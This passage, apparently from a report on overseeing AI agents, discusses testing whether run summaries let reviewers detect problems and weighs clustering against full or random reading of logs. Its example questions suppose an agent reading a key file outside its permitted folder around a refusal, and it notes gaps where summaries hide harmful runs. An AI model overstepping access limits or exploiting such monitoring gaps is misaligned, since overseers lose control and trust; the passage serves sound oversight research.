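In another test, one group of reviewers answers questions about what happened in a run from its summary, and a second group answers the same questions from the original records. The team then compares the groups' accuracy and time. *AgentGUI* reports a similar test, but it compared two viewers rather than a summary with the original records.

For the five example lines, the questions might be:

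- Did the agent read anything outside `/work/data`?
- Which tools did it use to read the key file?
- Did the refusal come before or after that?

A reviewer can't answer any of these questions from the summary "The agent read three files, ran one shell command and met one permission error". A test should score a reviewer who replies "I can't tell" differently from one who replies that the agent stayed in its folder, because the first knows to open the full record and the second has drawn a false conclusion. The correct answers should come from the full record or the operating system, because the model that wrote the summary could repeat its mistakes.

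*Observability and Incident Response in Managed Serverless Environments Using Ontology-Based Log Monitoring* (2024) measured how quickly and accurately 39 engineering students filtered logs, worked out the context of events and combined related activity. The students rated their own relevant expertise below 2.6 out of 5 on average. Students are suitable for testing whether newcomers can use a tool, but experienced investigators may work quite differently.

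### Weighing reading time against missed cases

Whether summaries are worth using depends on how many more cases reviewers miss with them, and how much harm each missed case does. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, two of them harmful, and each takes five minutes to read. Reading everything takes 83 hours and finds 90% of the harmful runs. Reading one run from each of 100 clusters takes about 8 hours and finds 60%. Clustering saves 75 hours and misses 0.6 more harmful runs on average, or one for every 125 hours saved. That rate may be acceptable if a missed case means a wrong figure in an internal report, but not if it means a deleted customer database.

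This comparison assumes that someone would otherwise read everything. If the reviewer has only 8 hours, the alternative is to read 100 runs at random, which would find 9% of the harmful ones. Clustering is much better than that, even though it misses some harmful runs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that the demands of oversight can outgrow people's ability to intervene. As agents produce more records, random sampling will become the more realistic alternative to compare with clustering.

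Summaries also take time to read. Several of the AI-written analyses in the Hugging Face investigation remained largely unread, and unread summaries don't save reviewers time or help them find problems. A team can avoid some of this waste by requesting only as many summaries as its reviewers can check, and by reading the full logs of the runs that could do the most damage.
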